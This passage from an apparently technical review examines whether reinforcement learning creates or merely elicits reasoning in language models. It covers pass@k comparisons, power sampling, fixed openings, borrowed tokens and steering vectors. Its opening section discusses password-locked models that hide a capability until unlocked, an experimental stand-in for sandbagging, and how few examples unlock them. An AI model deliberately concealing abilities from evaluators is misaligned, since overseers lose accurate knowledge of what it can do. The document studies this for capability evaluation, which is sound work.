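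To check whether the order of training mattered, the researchers ran a fifth task with very small transformers, which had to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned the functions first and received the lock afterwards, and others learned both at once. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though the number was still small. Adding the lock late therefore makes it easier to open, but is not the only reason these locks open easily.

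Fine-tuning may also recover some capability just by disrupting the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from the weak model, which should teach them nothing useful, and correctness still rose slightly on two of the four main tasks. The effect was much smaller than the gain from good examples and needed more training, so it can explain only a small part of the results.

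A password-locked model can already write the program, and training only has to remove the need for the password. A model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time has an undeveloped ability rather than a hidden one. Prompts and a few examples may get it to attempt the problem more often, but it still has to become more reliable at each step. If a few good examples fail to improve a model, that is evidence against a lock like the ones in these studies, but much weaker evidence about what longer training could develop.

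The effort needed to elicit an ability might help distinguish these cases. Harding and Sharadin proposed measuring this difficulty by the computation required, and one could also count fine-tuning examples or hours spent on prompts. An ability that appears after one example would already be present and easy to elicit, while one that needs a large, carefully chosen dataset would be hard to elicit or might not be there yet. Developers could use such measures to estimate roughly who could elicit the ability, since more people can type a five-word prompt than have good examples and access to the weights.

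These measures may not agree, however. In the models of Greenblatt and colleagues, the hidden programming ability took fewer examples to unlock than the knowledge behind MMLU. The order was reversed in the harder-to-unlock models of *The Elicitation Game*, where prompts recovered the multiple-choice ability but not the programming ability. The comparison is rough because the models and locks were different, but there is probably no single scale for how deeply an ability is hidden. The effort needed also depends on the quality of the examples and the tester's luck in finding a prompt. Any measurement gives only an upper limit on that effort, since someone else may find an easier way.

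## Comparing base and trained models by repeated sampling

Greenblatt and colleagues knew what their locked models could do because they had the password. An ordinary base model has no password, so researchers look for its unused abilities by sampling many answers to each problem. They do the same with a version trained with RLVR and compare pass@k for the two as k grows. If the base model catches up, it could already solve the problems that training seemed to teach it.

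### Estimating pass@k

A tester could draw k answers to each problem and count the problems with at least one success, but the result would vary a lot from one run to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced a steadier estimate. The tester draws n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, and counts the c correct ones. The estimate of pass@k for that problem is

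1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers.

Suppose a model writes four answers and one is correct. Three of the six possible pairs include the correct answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives only 44%. This shortcut in effect puts each answer back before drawing the next, so it also counts pairs made up of the same wrong answer twice, and its estimates are too low on average.

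Pass@k describes what a model can produce, which may be more than a user can get from it. One version of Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, solved 37.7% of 164 short problems with one attempt each. Within 100 attempts, it wrote at least one working program for 77.5% of them. Chen and colleagues also picked one attempt per problem without running the tests, choosing the one whose tokens the model rated most probable on average. Only 44.5% of those picks worked.

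### How the base model overtakes

Two invented problems show how the curves for a base model and a trained model can cross. Before training, a model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45.0% |
| 10 | 49.4% | 50.0% |
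| 100 | 81.7% | 50.0% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at the eleventh attempt. Real benchmarks mix many such problems, and *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives an upper limit on how many times the two models' curves can cross.

Yue and colleagues looked for crossings by comparing base models with publicly released versions that other groups had trained with RLVR, on six mathematics benchmarks. The base models were LLaMA-3.1-8B and members of the Qwen2.5 family with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without solved examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The largest k was 128 on some benchmarks and 1,024 on others.

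The trained models led at k = 1, and the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Tests of programming and visual mathematics showed the same pattern, although the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training.

The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had missed. On AIME24, the 30 questions of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one stretch of a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. The researchers concluded from such results that RLVR concentrates a model's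 probability on solutions already within its reach and loses some others. They explain that the training rewards only answers the model itself has sampled, and that answers far from what the base model would normally write are usually nonsense and earn no reward.

In a controlled run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
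|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on new problems rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4.

The evidence that training adds little at k = 256 is stronger than the evidence that it always narrows what the model can solve. Yue and colleagues also trained the model with six reinforcement learning algorithms. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six versions scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, compared with 96.2%). The base model left only 19 problems unsolved, so training could not have added much.

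The comparison could also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly tokens are sampled. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a success. RLVR usually makes answers less varied, so a temperature that suits the base model at large k may be too low for the trained one. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

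Their claim that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning paths rests partly on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens. The base model predicted the trained model's answers about as well as it predicted the more predictable of its own answers. That comparison used 16 answers from each model to two AIME24 problems. An average can also hide one decisive step. A single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 makes a complete answer 10,000 times less likely, but raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by less than 1%.

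### Trained models that stay ahead

The curves do not always cross. The *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) project trained many of the models in the comparison above, as well as Mistral-Small-24B, which that comparison left out. Averaged over AIME24 and AMC23, another competition set, the trained Mistral model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model at every k up to 128.

*ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, makes a stronger claim. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time and included kinds of reasoning task that were new to it. They reported that on many tasks the starting model never produced a correct answer, however often they sampled it, while the trained model succeeded every time. A finite number of samples can't show that the starting model would never succeed, but a change from no observed successes to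 100% is much larger than the differences of a few points on MATH500.

The ProRL team also acknowledged that pass@k showed some loss of reasoning capacity, according to Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Four members of that team later helped to write *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which found that more questions lost their verified solutions than gained one at the sampling budgets used.

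Even ordinary RLVR seems to make some new problems solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A non-trivial fraction became solvable during training, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains as training continued.

Some of those problems would probably have become "solvable" without any training. If a model solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256. A second set of 256 attempts from the unchanged model would then have a 40% chance of including a success. The right control is therefore a second round of sampling from the base model. This issue affects the paper's other experiment less, because that experiment compares scores on whole benchmarks. When training used only problems on which all eight attempts had failed, pass@256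 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

### Adding a teacher

That last result is surprising, because the usual training method learns nothing from a problem when every attempt at it fails. The method, called GRPO, draws a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer an advantage,

A = (r − r̄) / σ,

where r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. If all the answers fail, every r equals r̄ and every advantage is zero, usually with a tiny constant added to σ to avoid dividing by zero. Other ways of computing the advantage can still penalise failed answers, which may be how training on such problems helped.

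Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get past this dead zone by using a stronger model as a teacher. They sampled the student model 256 times per training problem to find the ones it rarely or never solved. The teacher wrote worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these, and the student trained first on the solutions and then with GRPO. After three such rounds, the student had seen a total of 60 to 103 worked solutions.

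They applied the curriculum to five models and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The effect of plain RLVR varied widely, however. It raised Qwen3-8B by 24.4 points on AIME 2025, more than the curriculum did, but lowered a Llama model by 18.2 points on MATH500.

The result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' earlier finding that learning from a stronger model's solutions lifted a model above its base at every k. Cai and colleagues compared only the starting model, plain RLVR and the full curriculum, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the worked solutions from that of the reinforcement learning that followed. But it suggests that very few solutions may be enough if the trainer picks the right problems.

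There are also reasons to be somewhat cautious about the numbers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the published pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the paper reports 86. One of the starting models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had already learned to write long solutions, yet it scored 0% and 3.3% at pass@1 on the two AIME sets. The paper does not state the maximum answer length. If a limit cut off solutions before the final answer, learning to finish sooner would raise pass@256 even if the model got no better at mathematics.

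### Training length, tasks and sampling budget

The studies that found the trained model ahead differ from the others in several ways at once, so their disagreement is hard to resolve. ProRL suggested that earlier experiments had covered only a single domain, such as mathematics, and had stopped before real exploration began. Longer training can't be the whole explanation, because in the run on 2,000 competition problems pass@256 kept falling as training continued. In a related experiment, drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly. Longer training may help only if it keeps finding new solutions.

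The choice of tasks probably matters more. Pretraining text is full of school and competition mathematics, so a base model has at least a small chance of solving most such problems and is likely to succeed if sampled enough times. It may almost never solve an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, even with many samples, so a trained model has more room to do better there. Training also affects problems within a single benchmark differently. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that concentrating a model's answers helps on easy problems but removes the variety needed for problems the model can barely solve.

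The comparison also depends on the largest k tested, because rare successes may appear only with more attempts. The trained Mistral model's lead at k = 128 might shrink or disappear with eight times as many samples. But the base model does not always catch up when given more samples. AceReason-Nemotron, another 2025 project that Wen and colleagues cite, reported gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024.

### Right answers by luck

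With that many attempts, a model can also succeed by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The chance of at least one correct guess is 1 − 0.999^256, or 22.6%, in 256 attempts, and 64% in 1,024. Guessing randomly 1,024 times per problem would solve about 19 of AIME24's 30 problems on average, as many as the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved. If a model could narrow the answer to numbers below 100, guessing among them would succeed 92% of the time within 256 attempts.

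Guessing helps a model more when its answers vary more, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 1,000 times has made only one distinct guess. Wu and colleagues found that some RLVR models became more varied in their wording while their final answers became more concentrated. A base model could therefore overtake a trained one at large k partly because it makes more distinct guesses.

A model can reach the right answer by accident even when it isn't purely guessing. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a problem whose answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability. The correct probability is 7/22, but a solution that arrives at 9/20 also gives 29.

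Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection. They found the same crossing on programming benchmarks, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance. For mathematics, they read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME24, they first removed problems that a base model could occasionally answer without any working, which left 18. The base model had a valid solution for five of the six hard problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six.

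This is good evidence that some of the base model's rare successes are real, but for AIME it comes from a handful of problems. It also depends on how strictly the reader judges the solutions. The paper prints two base-model solutions in full as correct, and one of them is to a problem that asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model reaches the right answer, 73, but makes two errors that cancel. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later writes 805 instead of 905. A reader might accept the solution because the final equation is the right one for the problem, or reject it for bad arithmetic.

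### Grading the reasoning

Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula as pass@k but counts only correct answers that follow from a correct chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR.

When only final answers were graded, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it, as in the earlier study. When the reasoning was graded too, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The difference was less apparent on MATH500 and AMC23, where the base model found valid solutions within a few attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. AIME 2025 is the better test because its problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

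One of the base model's accepted answers has the right result but wrong working, which is the kind of answer the stricter measure removes. The problem asks for the probability that a random red and blue colouring of an octagon's corners can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. The model counts 20 such colourings with two blue corners and 40 with three, when the true numbers are 28 and 56. Its count for four blue corners is also wrong, but the errors cancel out and the five cases add up to the correct 115 out of 256. This could be luck over many attempts, or the model could have memorised the published answer, since the problem dates from early 2024.

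The paper also offers a theorem to explain why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts reason correctly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed attempts reach it 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.27. Attempts with correct reasoning average 0.63 above that and flawed ones 0.07 below, so GRPO makes correct reasoning more common. The theorem assumes that correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does, which Wen and colleagues admit can fail.

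The theorem is still consistent with the view it was meant to challenge, that the capability originates in the base model. It explains how training makes valid reasoning more frequent when the model already produces some. If no attempt in a group is valid, there is no valid reasoning to reinforce. The gap on AIME at k = 1,024 is stronger evidence that training adds something new, but that gap depends on the grader.

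That grader is DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that scored 3.3% or less on AIME at pass@1 in the curriculum study. Those scores probably reflect that study's test settings more than the model's ability, and checking a solution can be easier than finding one. Still, an 8-billion-parameter model is grading competition mathematics solutions from models four times its size. Its instructions are to look for missing steps as well as errors, so a trained model that writes out more of its work could pass more often than a terse base model with equally sound ideas.

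To reduce mistakes, the researchers had the model check each solution three times. They reported results under three rules, which required one, most or all of the checks to approve. Repeating the check helps less than it seems to, because the same model tends to miss the same error each time. The researchers also read difficult cases and found that at least one of the rules always gave the right verdict. This is a weak test because whenever the three checks disagree, the most lenient rule accepts the solution and the strictest rejects it, so one of them must be right.

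At large k, the comparison depends heavily on whether the grader tends to approve flawed solutions or reject valid ones. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer to a problem 20 times by flawed reasoning, and the grader has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each solution. If its errors are independent, there is an 88% chance that it approves at least one, which helps the base model. Suppose instead that the base model has one valid solution in 1,024 attempts and the trained model has 500. If the grader often rejects valid work, the base model can easily lose its only success, while the trained model will almost certainly keep many.

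Wrongful rejections could therefore produce a gap like the one on AIME. The published cases mostly show the grader rejecting base-model solutions that are flawed, so they don't show how often it rejects sound ones. The gap persisted even under the rule that required only one approval, so wrongful rejections would have to be frequent to explain all of it. In a more convincing test, mathematicians would grade a random sample of both models' solutions without knowing which model wrote them.

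RLVR leaves some flawed reasoning in place. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still came from faulty reasoning. Because nearly all the answers were correct, the final-answer reward almost stopped distinguishing sound solutions from unsound ones on these problems.

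### Choosing a budget and a grader

Repeated sampling gives stronger evidence when it finds a solution than when it doesn't. One valid solution in 256 attempts shows that the base model could reach it within that many attempts. If all 256 fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level, and after 1,024 failures it could still be as high as 0.3%. Neither run of failures shows that a behaviour lies outside the model's accessible support unless the researcher has said how many attempts count as practical.

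The 450-step run described above sampled eight answers to each of 128 problems per step, or about 230 attempts per training problem and 460,000 in all. The per-problem budget is close to the 256 samples in the test. Someone who takes the whole run as the budget would need far more samples from the base model before calling an ability new.

Which model comes out ahead can depend on the grader, even when the sampling budget stays the same. On AIME at k = 1,024, the base model matches or beats the trained model when only final answers are graded, but the trained model is ahead when the reasoning is graded too. Anyone who claims that RLVR created an ability, or only brought it out, therefore has to specify both the budget and the grader. They should also specify the search method, because sampling whole answers is a crude way to find what a base model can do. Replacing a few tokens during generation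 may reach solutions that 256 ordinary attempts miss.

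## Changing a base model's tokens or internal states without training it

Repeated sampling leaves the way a base model generates answers unchanged, but researchers can also intervene during generation. They can favour the model's more probable answers, replace some of its tokens or alter its internal state without changing its weights. If a small intervention reproduces the gain from training, the model probably already had most of what the gain required.

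The strength of that inference depends on where the information in the intervention came from. Suppose a base model writes "23 + 34 =" and a trained model supplies "57". Only one token has changed, but the trained model did the addition. If a researcher instead makes the base model begin every answer with the same word, that word can't contain the answers to hundreds of problems.

### Favouring probable answers

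Karan and Du's method in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), called power sampling, uses only the model's own probabilities. It is meant to draw each answer x with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the model's probability for the whole answer. They set α to 4, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature to 1/α also favours probable text, but it sharpens each token's probabilities separately, without accounting for what may follow. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 40% of the time and then always finishes the same way. The other 60% of the time, it starts with B and then picks equally among three endings. The answer that starts with A has a probability of 0.4, and the other three have 0.2 each. With α at 2, low-temperature sampling squares the probabilities of the first token, so it starts with B 69% of the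 time. Power sampling squares the probabilities of whole answers, so it starts with A 57% of the time. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where a likely first step can lead only to unlikely continuations.

Sampling exactly in this way would require adding up p(x)^α over every possible answer, so they approximate it with a method called Metropolis–Hastings. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. A program then picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it. If x is the old version and x′ the new one, the program keeps x′ with probability

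min(1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)]),

where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current version is x. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block. On MATH500, the procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Karan and Du compared it with versions of the same models trained with GRPO on competition mathematics. HumanEval is the set of 164 programming problems first used to test Codex.

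| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered 25.2 of the 28.9 points that Qwen gained from training, but a low temperature alone recovered 19.4. Phi's lead over its trained version on HumanEval is less impressive because the mathematics training had made Phi worse at programming. Phi had already learned to follow instructions, so it isn't a base model.

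In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that this sampler and two later ones don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. One of the later methods develops many partial answers in parallel and copies the better ones. In a run with 64 partial answers, the final set had only six different beginnings. A simpler rule that regularly keeps and duplicates the most probable partial answers largely reproduced the gains. Talwar and colleagues also trained a model to match the power distribution directly. It came much closer to the target than the samplers had, but it improved on low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suited the task fairly well.

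Their results challenge the explanation of the gains more than the conclusion about latent ability, because selecting answers that the base model already gives a high probability still requires no outside information. But this helps only when those answers are correct. If a model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.6 and one wrong answer 0.4, setting α to 4 raises the correct answer's probability to 0.84, but would lower it to 0.16 if the starting probabilities were swapped. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that the best amount of sharpening varies from question to question. RLVR doesn't have this limitation, because a verifier can reward a correct answer even if the base model gave it a low probability.

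The difference seems to matter on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32% on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They then tried to reproduce the gain by intervening on the base model, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer.

Power sampling did not consistently improve scores. On the 2025 problems, it scored 13.75%, compared with 9.58% for ordinary sampling, but always choosing the most probable token scored 13.33%. On the other 90 problems, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.00%. On MATH500, power sampling beat ordinary sampling by 2.4 to 3.5 points across three base models, or 18% to 27% of the gain from training.

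Part of the problem on AIME was that power sampling produced more responses with no final answer (22.4%, up from 12.2%) and more that ended in repetition (13.1%, up from 6.7%). Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable text can also favour repetition. The sampler also made only ten rewriting attempts per block of 512 tokens, whereas Karan and Du made ten per 192. The result therefore shows a limit of this sampler at this compute budget, and a better sampler might do better.

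### The same opening for every problem

Choosing the first words of the answer takes much less compute. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens and let the base model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop with two line breaks and the second was "Okay". This raised its MATH500 score from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning (RL). For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised the score from 72% to 87%, about the same as its RL-trained version.

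They found these openings without an answer key. They listed the 20 openings the model was most likely to write, sampled 16 continuations of each on 30 training problems, and chose the opening whose continuations most often agreed on the final answer. Selecting one of 20 openings takes less than 5 bits, far fewer than even the shortest prompts take in the work on task complexity. Since the same opening was used for every problem and benchmark, almost everything needed for the gain must have been in the weights.

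Some of the gain may still come from presentation. The selection method counts a missing answer as disagreement, so it tends to favour openings that lead to a readable answer. Response length explains less of the gain. The opening made Olmo's responses about 40% longer, but the model still scored higher with it when the researchers cut all responses to the same length. Some other openings led to responses about twice as long as those from this opening, but the model scored lower with them than with no fixed opening.

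Wang and colleagues also traced the effect to particular training data. Olmo's mid-training, a late stage of pretraining, included synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning, 83% of which began with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the data and repeated mid-training. When they opened answers with "Chicken", the new model scored 37.2% on MATH500, while a model trained on the unedited data scored 2.4%. "Okay" still worked, probably because it had already helped before mid-training. In a similar experiment, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", which made "Think duck duck goose" about as effective an instruction as the usual one.

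So a base model may owe some of its reasoning ability to examples written to teach reasoning. It is fair to say that later reinforcement learning elicited an ability Olmo already had. But the result doesn't show that a model could acquire this ability from ordinary web text, because mid-training had supplied some of what people usually associate with post-training.

Reinforcement learning raised the probability of Olmo's useful opening from 14% to 65%, and of Qwen's from 4% to 58%. Before any training, fixing the opening made Olmo as accurate as about 100 steps of ordinary training did, and Qwen as accurate as about 50 steps did. Further training with the opening fixed added little accuracy over the rest of the 300 steps.

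Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their method replaces tokens in the base model's answers with tokens from the trained model, and every answer it produced began with "Alright". Making the base model begin with that word, without any other help, raised pass@1 on AIME from 10.00% to 13.23%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from training. That figure is uncertain because "Alright, I", which is even closer to how the trained model begins, gave only 11.61%, and the base model's score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.26% between runs.

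The two studies used different models, prompts, training runs and answer lengths, so it's unclear why their results differ. Harder problems can't fully explain the difference, since the openings Wang and colleagues chose also helped on AIME 2024. They found the best opening varies with the model and the prompt, so "Alright" may have been a worse fit for Qwen3-4B-Base.

### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

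To find the rest of the gain, Zhang and colleagues ran the base and trained models side by side on the same text. Where both models rated the same next token as most probable, the program sampled from the base model. Where they disagreed, it used the trained model's top choice. It did this for about 4% of the tokens, and pass@1 rose to 18.44%. The recovered share of the gain is

(18.44 − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00) = 90.5%,

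with a 95% confidence interval from 77.0% to 108.6%. On MATH500, the method recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

| Condition on the 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| Begin with "Alright", then use the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| Use the trained model's top token at disagreements | 18.44% | 43.33% |
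| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.48% | 20.83% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% |

At a disagreement, the program both stops choosing at random and uses the trained model's token. The third row tests the first change alone by using the base model's own top token instead. That added only 1.5 points to the effect of the opening, whereas the trained model's tokens added 5.2, so the gain after the opening depends mostly on which token the trained model chooses.

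One problem asks how many pairs of integers from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The solutions form two families of 51 and 67 pairs, which share the pair (0, 0), so the correct answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117. The base model failed in all 16 attempts, two of which reached 118. With borrowed tokens, it succeeded in ten. In one of these, the base model had just added 51 and 67 and was about to start a new section when the trained model replaced the heading mark with "Wait". The base model then wrote most of the check for overlap that found the shared pair.

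In that case, the base model could probably make the check but needed a prompt to do so. A similar "Wait" in another problem led the model to question whether the diagonals of a rhombus must lie along the axes. They don't have to, but the model kept that assumption and got the answer wrong.

Fixed rules for inserting such words did not reproduce the benefit. One rule inserted "Wait" whenever the base model started a new heading immediately after a formula, and it cut pass@1 to 4.48%. Another inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable next tokens. None of the 282 responses with six or more of these insertions was correct, even though the trained model uses the word between five and six times per response. Difficult problems may trigger more insertions, but the rule also seems to have done harm on problems that the base model could solve, where 27% of responses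 without an insertion were correct, compared with 2% of those with one.

These failures show that the word alone isn't enough, but the base model may still have been able to check its work, because the rules often interrupted reasoning that needed no check. A classifier that used only the base model's probabilities and the position in the text could predict where training had changed the model most. Given one position from the tenth where the two models' predictions differed most and one from the rest, it ranked the first higher 97% to 98% of the time. But the tested rules couldn't supply the right token for each position.

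### What borrowed tokens can prove

Borrowing tokens from the trained model shows where in an answer the gain arises, but it doesn't show that the base model already had the missing knowledge. The trained model bases each token on the problem and the answer so far, so the borrowed tokens carry information about that particular problem that a fixed opening can't.

That information could be substantial. With borrowed tokens, the average response was about 6,200 tokens long, nearly twice the base model's usual length, and about 250 of those tokens came from the trained model. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 whole numbers, so specifying it takes about 10 bits. If each borrowed token decided between two equally likely words, it would carry one bit, and the 250 tokens would carry 250 bits, 25 times as much as the answer.

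Most replacements do not look like leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.2% changed a number. But that is still about five changed numbers per response, and one can be enough to leak an answer. In a geometry problem, the trained model changed the length of a side from 0 to 6, which also fixed the position of a corner.

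*Sparse but Critical* (2026) swapped tokens between the base and trained models in both directions. Putting the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers tests whether those tokens are enough to produce the gain. Replacing them with the base model's tokens in the trained model's answers tests whether the gain depends on them. Neither swap shows whether the base model could have chosen the better tokens on its own.

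The combination of the two models did especially well with many attempts, solving 67.5% of the AIME problems at k = 256, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The 95% confidence interval for its lead over the trained model is 0.8 to 11.0 points, while the interval for its lead over the base model just includes zero. Generating 92% of responses entirely with the trained model and the rest entirely with the base model matched the combination at pass@1 but reached only 61.45% at k = 256, so the advantage seems to come from combining the models within each response.

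Zhang and colleagues infer that the trained model's own pass@256 understates the value of its token choices, because those choices helped solve more problems when the base model's greater variety remained. They don't claim that training created solutions beyond the base model's reach, since the combined system generates text differently from either model. Luck may also explain some of the combined system's lead over the trained model, because the grader checked only the final answer and the combined system tried more of them. In 16 attempts, it gave an average of 8.8 different answers per problem, compared with 8.0 for the trained model.

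### Steering internal states

Researchers can also intervene before the model chooses a token. At each layer, a transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its internal state. Adding another fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to that state can make the model more likely to produce a certain kind of text.

Training might teach a model new reasoning moves, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal, or it might teach the model when to use moves it already has. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used steering to separate these two possible effects. They sorted the sentences of a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories based on the model's internal states. For each category, they fitted one steering vector that, when added to the base model, made it more likely to predict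 the trained model's next token.

During the test, both models read the text the base model was writing. When their predictions differed, the trained model's internal state determined which category applied. The program then added that category's vector to the base model, with a strength set by a small network, and the base model chose the token.

They tested nine pairs of models. The trained models had learned by reinforcement learning, by distillation or by both.

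| Base and trained model | Test | Base | Steered base | Trained | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distillation | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distillation | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

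Steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four pairs trained by reinforcement learning. The paper reports an average of 11% for distillation, which matches its detailed results only if the average includes a model trained by both methods. The four models trained only by distillation average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning moves it already has, while distillation adds new moves or changes existing ones.

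A crude format rule is unlikely to explain these results, because the grader was a language model whose grades closely matched those of human graders. Two controls also support the method. Choosing a category at random reduced recovery from about 77% to 20–28%, and replacing the fitted vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

But the trained model supplied much of the information. It determined when to steer and in which direction, and its tokens were the targets for fitting the vectors. Fitting them is also a light form of training, though it doesn't change the base model's weights. Each vector contains far more numbers than the 13 parameters Morris and colleagues used to raise an instruction-tuned model's scores. Venhoff and colleagues reply that a few vectors, used on 5% to 12% of tokens, can't carry enough information to dictate correct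 answers. In principle they could, because choosing among eight vectors 50 times can convey 150 bits. But the reply is plausible, because it's hard to see how vectors that serve every problem would encode the answer to a particular one.

The contrast with distillation is more informative than the 76% alone, since the same method could have passed on information in both cases. The contrast still has more than one explanation. A model trained by reinforcement learning learns from its own outputs, so it may keep a style that the base model can easily imitate. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that better vectors might recover more from the distilled models. A stronger test of the base model would use its own internal state to decide when to steer.

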